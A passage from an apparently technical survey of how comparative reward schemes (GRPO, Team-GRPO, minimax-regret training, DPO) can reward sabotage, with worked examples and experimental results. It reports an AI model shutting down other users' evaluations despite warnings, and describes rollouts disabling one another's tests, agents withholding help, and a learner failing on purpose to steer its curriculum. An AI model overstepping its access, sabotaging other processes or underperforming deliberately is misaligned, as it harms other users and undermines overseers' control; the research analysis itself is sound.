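Suppose each of two answers earns its quality plus a bonus if the two differ. Both receive the same bonus, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts one reward from the other:

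(quality₁ + bonus) − (quality₂ + bonus) = quality₁ − quality₂

In groups of two, the advantages are the same as they would be without the bonus, however large the bonus is, so the model learns to give its single best answer every time. In larger groups, part of the bonus remains. Its weight relative to the correct gradient is (K − 2)/(2(K − 1)), where K is the group size. This is one-third for groups of four, three-sevenths for groups of eight, and always less than half.

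When the reward multiplies quality by variety, as in DARLING, GRPO can favour an answer that lowers both its own reward and that of the other answer in its group. Suppose a group contains a weak answer of quality 0.6 and a strong answer of quality 1. Each answer's reward is its quality × (1 + 2*d*), where *d* is 1 if the two answers differ in content and 0 if they don't.

| | Weak answer's reward | Strong answer's reward | Weak answer's advantage |
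|---|---|---|---|
| Different content | 1.8 | 3.0 | −0.6 |
| Same content | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.2 |

When the weak answer repeats the strong answer's content, its score falls by 1.2 points and the strong answer's score falls by 2, so the weak answer's advantage rises. The model has no access to the strong answer while writing the weak one. But a weak answer is more likely to overlap with the strong one if it uses the model's most common idea, so training discourages weak, common answers less than weak, original ones.

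### Credit for marginal contribution

Gao and colleagues propose a corrected method, Team-GRPO, which credits each answer with what it adds to the group. An answer's advantage is *K* times the group's average reward, minus *K* times the average after removing that answer and recalculating the other rewards. The subtracted term doesn't depend on the answer, so the baseline proof applies again.

In an example group of three answers, two share an idea and have a quality of 0.9 each. The third has an unusual idea and a quality of 0.3. Each answer's reward is its quality plus a bonus, which is the fraction of the other answers with a different idea. The group's average reward is 1.37.

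| | Reward | GRPO advantage | Group's average without it | Team-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each common answer | 1.4 | +0.03 | 1.60 | −0.7 |
| Unusual answer | 1.3 | −0.07 | 0.90 | +1.4 |

GRPO slightly discourages the unusual answer because it earns less than the other two. But the other two would earn no bonus without it, so Team-GRPO strongly encourages it.

Researchers who study multi-agent systems call this kind of credit a difference reward. A firm could give Ruth a difference reward by paying her for the change she makes to its total sales. If she made Karim lose a sale, she would lose as much pay as if she had lost the sale herself.

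A difference reward still makes a comparison, between the group's result with the agent and its result without the agent. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) uses this kind of credit for teams of language models. It proves that the credit does not bias an agent's update, assuming the result without the agent is independent of what the agent did. If an agent could hide the team's shared notes before someone measured how the team does without it, it could make its contribution look larger.

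Gao and colleagues found that Team-GRPO's updates varied 1.1 to 2.1 times as much as RLOO's for groups of four or more. Team-GRPO needs no extra model calls when the reward compares answers in pairs, but it needs another judgment for each answer when a judge scores the group as a whole. In a group of two, removing one answer leaves nothing to compare the other with, so the method must estimate the baseline from the remaining answer and from other prompts.

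A developer could instead keep GRPO and increase the bonus to make up for the lost weight. For a simple bonus for differing, multiplying it by 3 for groups of four or by 7/3 for groups of eight compensates exactly. This can't work for groups of two, where the bonus cancels whatever its size. It also doesn't fully work when the reward multiplies graded quality by distance. In exact calculations, the best bonus then brought GRPO to 11%, 89% and 96% of the best achievable reward for groups of two, four and eight.

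### The formula against trained models

Gao and colleagues first tested the theory on multiple-choice prompts, where they could read the probability of each answer directly from the model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to choose among four options with qualities of 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each choice also earned a bonus of up to 1 for differing from the others in its group. The theory predicts how often the model will choose each option after training with each method. The last column of the table below is derived from these predicted shares.

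| Method and group size | Best option's share, predicted | Best option's share, trained | Average reward with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 2 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| GRPO, 4 | 87.5% | 87.8% | 1.16 |
| GRPO, 8 | 79.2% | 79.7% | 1.23 |
| REINFORCE, 2 | 75.0% | 75.8% | 1.25 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 | 53.7% | 54.1% | 1.32 |

In all 12 runs for which the theory gives an exact answer, the predicted and trained shares differed by a total of at most 1.8 percentage points across the four options. With two answers, GRPO chose the best option every time, even when the researchers raised the bonus to 5.

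The next experiment used GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions with the answers people gave in many countries. The model had to answer as a randomly selected adult from a given country, with the aim that its answers would vary as that country's do. The reward for each answer was twice the share of the population that gave it, minus the fraction of the group that gave the same answer. The average reward is highest when the distribution of the model's answers matches the population's. In a group of two answers, the penalty for giving the same answer cancels, so GRPO should train the model to give only the majority's answer.

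After 200 training steps, the researchers measured the squared error between the model's answers and the population's on 510 unseen questions. The untrained model's error was 0.197.

| Group size | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.491 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Team-GRPO | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.077 |

GRPO with two answers made the model much worse than before training. On 97% of the test items, at least nine in ten of its answers were the same. REINFORCE reached 0.131, between the other two methods, as expected from its α of zero. Gao and colleagues made these predictions before running the experiment, so the agreement is more convincing than an explanation fitted afterwards.

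NoveltyBench, a test of variety in open-ended answers, is closer to ordinary use. The researchers trained on 4,000 prompts with a DARLING-style reward and tested on 400 others, with ten answers to each. The benchmark counts how many of the ten are distinct and calculates a "utility", which adds up the quality of the new answers and gives later ones less weight.

| Method and group size | Distinct answers | Utility | Quality of first answer |
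|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4.33 | 4.01 | 7.58 |
| GRPO, 2 | 2.65 | 3.44 | 9.04 |
| Team-GRPO, 2 | 4.56 | 4.61 | 8.51 |
| GRPO, 8 | 3.51 | 4.12 | 9.07 |
| Team-GRPO, 8 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 8.70 |

When asked for a random prime number between 1 and 50, the model trained with GRPO on groups of two picked 23 in seven of ten answers, while the model trained with Team-GRPO named six different primes.

GRPO gave the better first answer, so someone who asks a question only once would be slightly better off with it. It failed only at variety, which the developer had tried to reward. Training on quality would reduce variety somewhat under any method, and with a small diversity bonus the two methods ended close together. But increasing the bonus made GRPO's answers less varied and Team-GRPO's more varied. The formula predicts this result, which a general loss of variety would not explain.

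GRPO works with some group-dependent rewards. If several answers solve a problem and split one unit of credit, GRPO does as well as Team-GRPO at getting at least one correct answer. Rewarding each answer only for the share of the group it beats is also harmless.

In these experiments, the model learns to repeat popular answers, and the harm comes entirely from the reward formula. The competing answers are all samples from one policy, and the update changes that policy, so no answer persists to benefit from beating the others. The answers also don't interfere with how one another are written. The experiments are therefore not evidence that models learn to attack rivals.

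### Rollouts that share files and servers

Agents that edit files or use websites can interfere with one another directly if their rollouts share an environment. Suppose A, B, C and D are now four attempts to fix a bug on one computer, and only A and B have succeeded. If A shuts down the program that tests B's code, B's reward falls from 1 to 0, and A's advantage rises from 0.5 to 0.75 although its own work is no better.

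The update would then reinforce the shutdown along with the bug fix. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. It therefore cannot separate the steps that solved the task from those that spoiled another attempt. Gao and colleagues' proof assumes the model produces the answers independently, so it doesn't strictly cover rollouts that interact, but subtracting the group's average has the same effect here.

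Such interference is a practical problem even when no agent intends it. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) gives the example of one attempt's test program killing another's. *Spreadsheet-RL* (2026) warns that if rollouts use the same file path, one can overwrite another's edits or corrupt the file that determines the reward. Its training system gives each rollout its own folder and copy of the workbook. *AMBER* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, runs a separate copy of the site for each rollout whose task involves changing it. Developers need this isolation anyway to obtain correct rewards, and it also removes the opportunity for sabotage.

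The proof that a baseline leaves the update unbiased also depends on isolation in more complicated systems. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), a model can hand parts of a task to copies of itself, so each attempt becomes a tree of rollouts, and its baseline is computed from the other trees. The paper proves that this baseline does not bias the update, even for the copies, but the proof assumes that the trees are independent. That assumption would fail if the trees shared a server that one of them could overload.

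*BunshinRL* (2026) notes that restoring an agent's workspace cannot undo what the agent did to outside services. Even with separate workspaces, several rollouts may send requests to the same service, and one could use up a shared limit and make the others fail.

AI agents have already damaged shared systems outside such comparisons. Anthropic reports that when a researcher asked an earlier version of its Claude Mythos Preview model to stop one evaluation on a server, the model shut down all similar evaluations, including other users', despite specific warnings to be careful. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) mentions programs that overloaded some small code-hosting websites while collecting training data. These cases show that interference is possible, but they provide little evidence about what GRPO would reinforce, because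 neither involved a known gain from others' losses. There seems to be no published case of a model learning through GRPO to wreck the other rollouts in its group.

### Shared markets, games and teams

In training environments where agents are supposed to affect one another, it matters whether the baseline comes from the opponent or from other attempts by the same player.

Piche and colleagues trained pairs of language models on games in which each player can gain at the other's expense, but both do better if they cooperate. They compared each player's result with that player's results in other runs of the game that started from the same random conditions. *Strat-Reasoner* (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026) similarly resamples a player's reasoning at one point in a game and compares the samples with one another. Neither baseline gives a player extra credit for the opponent's losses.

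The models in Piche and colleagues' experiments still became greedy in all three games because exploiting the other player raised their own reward. Models can therefore learn to harm others without relative scoring, and harmful play in a shared game is not by itself evidence that the baseline caused it.

Models may also fail to learn harmful behaviour that would increase their reward. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), small language models trained with GRPO set prices in a simulated market. When a model trained against a rival that kept undercutting it, it learned to match the price cuts. A price war would have raised its profits by deterring the rival, but the models rarely tried one, so none learned to wage one. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned to wage them, though mostly only in situations like those where they had been forced. Models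 could fail to learn sabotage for the same reason, and a model that explores more might learn it.

Members of a team with a common reward have the opposite incentive, because harming a teammate would lower their own reward. In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained teams of models with a common reward, comparing each attempt with other attempts at the same task. Training was unstable because one average suited some roles badly, and they fixed this by giving each role its own baseline.

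The closest thing to evidence of sabotage under GRPO is an experiment on withheld help. In *s3*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) trained teams of four copies of a small language model. Each copy received a private number and could message the others, and the team succeeded if any member submitted all four numbers in order. Eight teams attempted each problem.

When teammates shared a reward and training compared whole teams, 93% of teams succeeded on new problems. When training rewarded each agent only for its own correct list and compared it with all 32 agents, including its teammates, success was only 13%. In that version, more and more agents waited to read their teammates' numbers before sending their own, and many eventually sent nothing.

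Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods problem, in which everyone benefits from sharing but each agent would rather let the others do it. Measuring each agent's reward against its teammates' may have made sharing even less likely. If an agent's message enabled all three teammates to succeed, the average reward of the 32 agents would rise by 3/32, so the sender's advantage would fall by about 0.09 before rescaling. But an agent also gained nothing by sending its number, and writing a message used tokens, which slightly reduced the reward for success. The experiment cannot separate these causes, and it had only one training run per condition.

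In a second task, the agents kept cooperating as they searched a maze for an exit. Under individual rewards, only the first agent to reach the exit earned anything, so an agent could have gained by sending its teammates the wrong way. Yet these teams succeeded about as often as teams with a shared reward, which makes widespread deception unlikely. The agents had started from examples of honest communication, and useful reports from teammates helped each of them find the exit.

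Comparing each agent only with members of other teams would show how much the baseline contributed to the silence in the number task. The individual reward would stay the same, but helping a teammate would no longer lower the sender's advantage.

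## Regret-based objectives: which comparator, measured from where

Regret is the best achievable result, by some stated standard, minus the result obtained. Training a model to keep its regret low therefore rewards its result minus a comparator, which is that best achievable result. The comparator is hypothetical, so the model has no rival to attack. Under some definitions, however, the model can reduce its regret by doing damage that lowers the best result still achievable.

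### Regret from the start and from a later state

Suppose an agent runs a machine that could earn 10 points in a day. The agent breaks the machine, after which no policy could earn more than 4, and then earns all 4. V\*(s) is the highest average total that any policy could still earn from state *s*.

- **Regret from the starting state** is V\*(s₀) minus the agent's total, where s₀ is the state in which the task began. Here it is 10 − 4 = 6.
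- **Regret from a later state** *s* is V\*(s) minus what the agent earns from *s* onwards. Just after the breakage, it is 4 − 4 = 0.

A second agent leaves the machine intact but runs it imperfectly and earns 8.

| | Best available at the start | Best available after the first step | Earned | Regret from the start | Regret after the first step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the machine imperfectly | 10 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
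| Breaks the machine | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 |

An objective based on the last column would favour the agent that broke the machine. Regret measured from the start avoids this flaw because the agent cannot change V\*(s₀), so the second of the three conditions for a sabotage incentive fails.

A developer might choose the later comparator without noticing. For example, a reviewer could judge a coding agent each morning by how much it achieves with the code as it stands, even though the agent wrote most of that code the day before. *TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) also defines regret from the learner's current state, but uses it to choose training tasks. The learner's reward doesn't depend on this regret, so the learner gains nothing by lowering it.

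### Charging the damage to the right step

Training can measure each step from the current state and still penalise the damage, provided it counts the fall in V\*. Let r_t be the reward at step *t*, and define the loss of that step as

loss_t = V\*(s_t) − [r_t + V\*(s_{t+1})]

This is the best total available before the step, minus what the step earned and the best total still available after it. It is the negative of an advantage whose baseline is the optimal value. When the losses of all *T* steps are added, every intermediate V\* appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum "telescopes":

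loss₀ + loss₁ + … + loss_{T−1} = V\*(s₀) − (r₀ + r₁ + … + r_{T−1}) − V\*(s_T)

No reward is available after the last step, so V\*(s_T) is zero and the losses sum to the regret from the start. In the example, breaking the machine has a loss of 10 − (0 + 4) = 6 and the work that follows has a loss of 4 − (4 + 0) = 0, so all of the regret is assigned to the step that caused the damage.

This depends on correct values. If the training system wrongly assigned the broken machine a value of 10, the breakage would have a loss of 10 − (0 + 10) = 0 and the later work would have a loss of 10 − (4 + 0) = 6. The total would still be 6, but an algorithm that penalized each action only for its own loss would discourage the later work instead of the breakage.

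### Opponents that react

In repeated play, an agent's moves can change how its opponents behave. The reward in round *t* may then depend on all the agent's moves so far, so write it as u_t(a₁, …, a_t). Two definitions of regret compare the agent's total with that of the best single action *a*, repeated in every round:

external regret = max over *a* of Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, a) − Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

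policy regret = max over *a* of Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a₁, …, a_t)

External regret keeps the opponents' actual moves and changes only the agent's. Policy regret, which Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) defined in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, also accounts for how the opponents would have reacted if the agent had played action *a* from the beginning.

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much the two can differ. In each round, both players earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. The agent plays 100 rounds against an opponent that plays tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the agent's previous move.

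| Agent's play | Agent's total | Best fixed action against the actual moves | External regret | Best fixed action with reactions | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 104 | 104 | 0 | 300 | 196 |
| Always cooperate | 300 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 0 |

The agent that always defects has no external regret, although it earns about a third of what it could have. Its defection made the opponent defect from the second round on, and against those moves cooperating would have earned only 3 points. The agent that cooperates earns far more but has an external regret of 200, because regret is calculated as if the opponent would have gone on cooperating through 100 defections.

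Arora, Dekel and Tewari point out that a designer can exploit this with an algorithm that looks for an action the opponent always answers by making every option in the next round as bad as possible. By repeating that action, the algorithm keeps its regret small, because every alternative looks equally bad. It is then "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad", where the competitors are the alternative actions. This resembles sabotage of a comparator, except that the agent hurts itself rather than a rival.

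Sometimes an agent can keep its external regret low only by doing badly. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018) give an example in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*. The agent earns half a point for repeating the action of its last two rounds, 1 point for switching after two identical actions, and nothing if its last two actions differed. Always repeating one action earns half a point per round, but it adds half a point of external regret each round because switching would have earned 1. Alternating between two actions soon earns nothing, but it then adds no external regret because neither action would have earned anything.

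Policy regret, like regret from the start, has a fixed comparator, but it is harder to minimise because the agent never sees how opponents would have reacted to a different history. Arora and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent, since an opponent might punish one unlucky first move forever. If the opponent remembers only a limited number of recent moves, the agent can repeat each action long enough to see the reaction. Their method turns an algorithm whose external regret grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*, into one whose policy regret grows at most with T^(2/3). *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) achieves square-root growth for policy regret, even when the players see only part of the situation. The proof assumes limited memory and an opponent whose response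 changes smoothly with the agent's policy.

The two measures can also agree. The 2018 paper proves that if both players use algorithms that keep external regret low and react only slightly to recent moves, both also have low policy regret. Even so, in the prisoner's dilemma both end up defecting almost all the time and earn only about 1 point per round. Neither has much policy regret, because a few rounds of cooperation would not have changed the other's behaviour.

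An agent measured against a fixed comparator can also still harm others. Against an opponent that always cooperates, always defecting earns 500 points and has a policy regret of zero. The agent harms the opponent by defecting because defecting raises its own score, and ordinary rewards would encourage it to do so just as much.

### Minimax-regret training

Models trained by trial and error often fail when their surroundings change, so developers train them in many versions of an environment, called levels. Choosing levels at random, known as domain randomization, rarely produces interesting ones. An adversary that designs levels to minimize the learner's score can make them impossible, for example by building mazes with no path to the goal.

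In minimax-regret training, the adversary instead picks the levels where the learner's regret is largest, and the learner tries to minimise that largest regret. An impossible maze has zero regret because no policy could solve it, so the adversary gains nothing by building one. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) compares two policies. One scores 0 in each of two levels, and the other scores 100 in the first level and −1 in the second. A learner that maximised its worst score would choose the first policy. But the first policy's largest regret is 100 and the second's is 1, so a minimax-regret learner would choose the second.

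Exact regret requires the best policy for every level, which developers rarely have. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second learner:

1. A designer model builds a maze by placing the start, the goal and the walls.
2. The protagonist, which is the model the developer wants to train, tries to solve the maze. A second learner, the antagonist, tries to solve the same maze separately.
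3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's.
4. Training rewards the designer and the antagonist with the estimated regret, and the protagonist with its negative.

All three rewards are comparisons, but only the designer can act on the others' scores within a maze.

| | Gains if the protagonist's score | Gains if the antagonist's score | Can change another's score in the maze? |
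|---|---|---|---|
| Protagonist | Rises | Falls | No |
| Antagonist | Falls | Rises | No |
| Designer | Falls | Rises | Yes, by where it places things |

The designer has no score of its own in the maze, so it can gain only by changing the other two agents' scores. The developer wants it to hinder the protagonist, because the protagonist learns from the mazes it fails. The designer also gains when the antagonist succeeds, which keeps the mazes solvable and fairly easy. If the score includes a bonus for speed, estimated regret is largest in the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

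Each learner would gain from the other's failure, and only their separate copies of the maze stop them from causing it. Suppose they shared one maze, where the protagonist would score 0.6 and the antagonist 0.8. If the protagonist could block a corridor and lower these scores to 0.5 and 0.3, its reward would rise from −0.2 to 0.2 even though its own score fell. With separate copies, the protagonist's actions in the maze do not affect the antagonist's score.

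One indirect route remains. The protagonist's failures influence which mazes the designer builds next, so it could in principle fail on purpose to steer the designer towards mazes that suit it. But each update credits the protagonist only with its result in the current maze, so training should not reinforce deliberate failure.

Since neither learner can affect the other's score, the subtraction mainly adds noise to their rewards. When Dennis and colleagues rewarded each learner with its own score, while still rewarding the designer with the estimated regret, the learners solved more complex mazes. Dennis and colleagues suspect that regret was too noisy a reward, because each learner's reward varied with the other's luck. A piece rate likewise makes Ruth's pay less noisy when she and Karim share little luck. However, in the tests on unfamiliar mazes, the best version of PAIRED rewarded the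 learners with regret.

In those tests, PAIRED's protagonist solved a hand-designed labyrinth in 40% of trials and a harder maze in 18%. Learners trained against an adversary that minimised their score solved them in 10% and 0% of trials, and learners trained with domain randomization solved neither. Dennis and colleagues also proved that the protagonist's policy minimises its largest regret if the three models reach an equilibrium in which the designer and antagonist jointly respond as well as possible. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* that neural networks are unlikely to reach such an equilibrium in training, so the proof provides a weaker guarantee in practice than it seems to.

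### How regret estimates go wrong

The accuracy of PAIRED's regret estimate depends on how well its antagonist performs. If both learners fail a maze that a better one could solve, the estimated regret is zero although the true regret is large, and the designer gets no reward for building more mazes like it. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism and describes an alternative that trains a separate expert for each level. This takes a lot of compute, and the expert may also perform below the optimum on hard levels.

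Later methods mostly don't use an antagonist. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) stores randomly generated levels and trains more often on those with high estimated regret, and ACCEL also makes small changes to the stored levels. Both estimate regret using the learner's value function, which predicts how much reward it will get. One common estimate, positive value loss, averages how much better than predicted an attempt goes, counting shortfalls as zero. Another, MaxMC, subtracts the predicted reward from the highest the learner has achieved on that level.

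Both can count luck as room to improve. Suppose a fair coin toss gives the learner a score of 1 or 0, regardless of what the learner does. No policy can average more than 0.5, so a learner that averages 0.5 has no regret. But MaxMC subtracts 0.5 from a best result of 1 and gives a regret of 0.5. PAIRED has the same problem when it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average, which Dennis and colleagues did to reduce noise. If two equally good learners each made four attempts at the coin toss, the estimated regret would average 0.44.

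There is evidence that these estimates also failed for other reasons. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested them on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task, spread evenly from those the robot never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate. Positive value loss was so erratic that it gave high priority to many levels the robot had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicted its own results badly because it saw little of its surroundings. Exact regret worked well where they could compute it, so the problem was with the estimates.

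They proposed choosing levels by "learnability", p(1 − p), where *p* is the learner's success rate. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, for levels the learner solves half the time, and zero for those it always or never solves. Choosing levels this way beat PLR and ACCEL in four test environments. But the coin toss also has a learnability of 0.25, although it offers nothing to learn. Monette and colleagues point out that learnability is the variance of the results, and extend it only to environments without randomness.

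Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* why the older estimates miss hard levels. Positive value loss is high when an attempt goes better than expected, but attempts at hard levels tend to go worse. MaxMC needs at least one good result, which is rare on a hard level. Their own estimate measures how far an attempt falls short of the best outcome that the value function predicted along the way. It greatly improved PLR in mazes with a locked door, where learnability did poorly. However, an overoptimistic value function can give an impossible level a high score, so they set the score to zero for any level the learner has never solved, which also excludes solvable levels that are still too hard.

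Even with a correct estimate of regret, the adversary can choose unhelpful levels. Monette and colleagues give the example of a level with a top score of 1 where hidden information or chance prevents any learner from averaging more than 0.7. If the comparator is 1, regret never falls below 0.3, and the adversary may keep choosing the level after the learner has nothing more to gain from it. Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026), in *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, saw a similar pattern in simulated physics tasks, where PLR kept giving high priority to complex levels that the learner rarely solved. The learner may have been part of the cause, since limiting the size of its parameters and changing how it predicted values improved its results under the same rule for choosing levels.

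*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) abandons regret and chooses levels by how much a trial update changes the learner's parameters. On unfamiliar mazes, its average score, excluding the best and worst quarters of results, was 0.96, compared with 0.81 for the strongest earlier method. Random outcomes change the parameters too, so this measure might also count noise as progress.

In PLR and ACCEL, these errors in the regret estimate waste practice but don't reward sabotage, because the learner is rewarded for its ordinary score and the estimate only selects levels. The risk would be greater if a developer rewarded the learner for low estimated regret. Under MaxMC, for instance, a learner that never did well on a level would keep its comparator low, just as a model scored against its own first attempt can gain by starting badly.

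### Reducing goal misgeneralization

The strongest argument for regret-based training concerns goal misgeneralization, in which a model stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give the example of a simulated mouse rewarded for finding cheese that is nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

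Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels and elsewhere in the other 1%, and finding it is worth 1 point. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that comes within 0.01 of the best possible average may not correct this mistake. But the mouse's regret is close to 1 in a maze where the cheese is elsewhere, and an adversary that maximises regret will pick such mazes until the mouse learns to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if a policy's largest regret is within a small margin of the minimum, its average result after deployment is within the same margin of the best possible, however common the unusual levels become. They measure regret from the start of each level, so the mouse can't reduce it by spoiling the maze.

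They tested this in three environments and varied the share of "distinguishing" levels, where the intended goal and the mistaken one require different behaviour. In two environments, domain randomization led to the wrong goal until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. The threshold was about 1% in the third. In the cheese-in-the-corner mazes, every regret-based method they tested already reliably led to the intended goal at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret did so in all three environments at every positive share they tested, down to one level in 100,000.

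These results come from small mazes, where an algorithm could calculate the best possible score exactly. The method also requires that the reward be correct in the distinguishing levels and that the adversary can find or create them.

With estimated regret, the results were less consistent. In one of the two environments where domain randomization had needed about 10%, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and the mistaken goal is to collect more keys than it needs. ACCEL did worse there than domain randomization when it estimated regret as the gap between the mouse's best past result and its current average. Chests were scarce in the distinguishing levels, so the mouse seldom reached a high score by chance. Its best past result therefore stayed low, and the estimate missed much of the regret in the levels the mouse most needed to practise.

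## Comparative judgments: preference losses, debate and ranked models

Developers often train and rank models using judgments that answer A is better than answer B, because people find it easier to compare two answers than to score either one alone. Whether this rewards sabotage depends on where B comes from. B may be a stored answer, a live opponent's argument, or the work of a rival whom A's author also helps to judge.

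### Learning from stored pairs

A preference dataset contains prompts, each with two answers and a verdict on which is better. The usual way to turn such verdicts into scores is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It gives each answer *y* a score r(y) and assumes that a judge prefers A to B with probability

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Equal scores give A a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives it 73% and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to both doesn't change it.

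In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first train a reward model to predict the verdicts. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting from the reference policy, the model as it was before this stage. The reward in this second step depends only on the score of the model's own answer, not on any rejected answer, so the first of the three conditions for a sabotage incentive is not met.

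Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, set out the derivation. The policy π that earns the most reward after the drift penalty satisfies

r(y) = β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Here π_ref is the reference policy, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z depends on the prompt but not on the answer. Z therefore cancels when the Bradley–Terry model subtracts one score from the other. If Δ(y) is the change in an answer's log-probability since training began, the loss for one pair is

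loss = −log σ(β[Δ(preferred) − Δ(rejected)])

Suppose β is 0.1. Before training, both changes in log-probability are zero and the loss is 0.693. If training then lowers the preferred answer's log-probability by 1 and the rejected answer's by 3, the gap is −1 − (−3) = 2 and the loss falls to 0.598. A drop of 1 in log-probability divides the probability by about 2.7. The table compares this result with a more desirable one that has the same loss.

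| | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer gains what the rejected one loses | 70% | 10% | 20% | 0.598 |
| Preferred answer loses 1 unit, rejected one loses 3 | 15% | 2% | 83% | 0.598 |

In the last row, the model has learned to prefer the right answer to the wrong one, but it now usually gives neither.

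### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement. They call it benign if the probability moves to answers as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones. In one experiment, they trained small models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to 1% on average, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

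Razin and colleagues attribute this to the model representing "No" and "Never" in similar ways. An update that makes one less likely therefore tends to make the other less likely too. The part of the update that the two answers do not share can make words with quite different meanings more likely.

The same thing happened when the researchers trained models solely to refuse unsafe requests. The models wrote both answers in each pair, and for more than 70% of the prompts both were refusals. After training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

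Displacement also occurs outside the training data. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on test prompts. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a run in which the probability of the preferred answer rose slightly and then fell, while that of the rejected answer fell throughout.

How much displacement matters depends on the task. DPO has often made models better at following instructions, which suggests to Razin and colleagues that displacement is often harmless there. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) goes further and argues that spreading probability over more answers is part of learning complex preferences. That defence is weakest in mathematics, where few answers are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics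 and reasoning.

One fix is to remove pairs whose answers are too similar. Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs that were least similar by their measure, and this prevented the fall in refusals. Adding a term to the loss that rewards the preferred answer's own probability also prevented the fall, but raised refusal rates less. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and trains in a planned order, and it outperformed two methods that add a term to the loss.

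Pipano and colleagues changed the drift penalty instead. They proved that the DPO loss is also consistent with a penalty that covers only the answers in the dataset. Under that weaker penalty, if some answer outside the dataset would earn at least as much reward, the best policy cuts every answer in the dataset, including the preferred ones, to at most 37% of its original probability. Their alternative, SquaredPO, divides each change in log-probability by the ratio of the new probability to the old. In the example, the preferred answer's drop of 1 unit would count as 2.7 units. The rejected answer's drop would count for even more, so the training loss would still fall, but it would reach a low value after much smaller changes. When they trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO.

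### Whether displacement is sabotage

Nothing the model writes can change a stored answer or the verdict on it, so the second condition fails and DPO on stored pairs gives no incentive for sabotage. All three conditions would hold if the comparator were instead the model's own probability of giving the rejected answer, which training does change. Even then, "sabotage" would be the wrong word, because no rival's result suffers and the developer wants the rejected answer to become less likely.

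Displacement shares a weakness with tournaments. When Ruth and Karim spoil each other's sales equally, the gap between them stays the same, while the firm loses sales from both. Likewise, a training loss that depends only on a gap doesn't change when both sides get worse equally. But the two problems need different repairs. Sabotage stops when the agent can't affect the comparator. A model already can't affect a stored answer, so to prevent displacement a developer has to change the data or make the loss depend on the preferred answer's own probability.

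The case is less clear when both answers are new, because a judge who sees both may let one affect the assessment of the other. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that the model Mistral-7B, acting as a judge, rated the same answer higher when the other answers were correct and lower when they were wrong. Other judges reacted the opposite way. An answer can therefore change a rival's rating without changing the rival's text. A model could in principle learn to exploit this, but it would need to learn how a particular judge reacts, and giving a bad answer would usually lower the model's own rating too.

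### Debate before a judge

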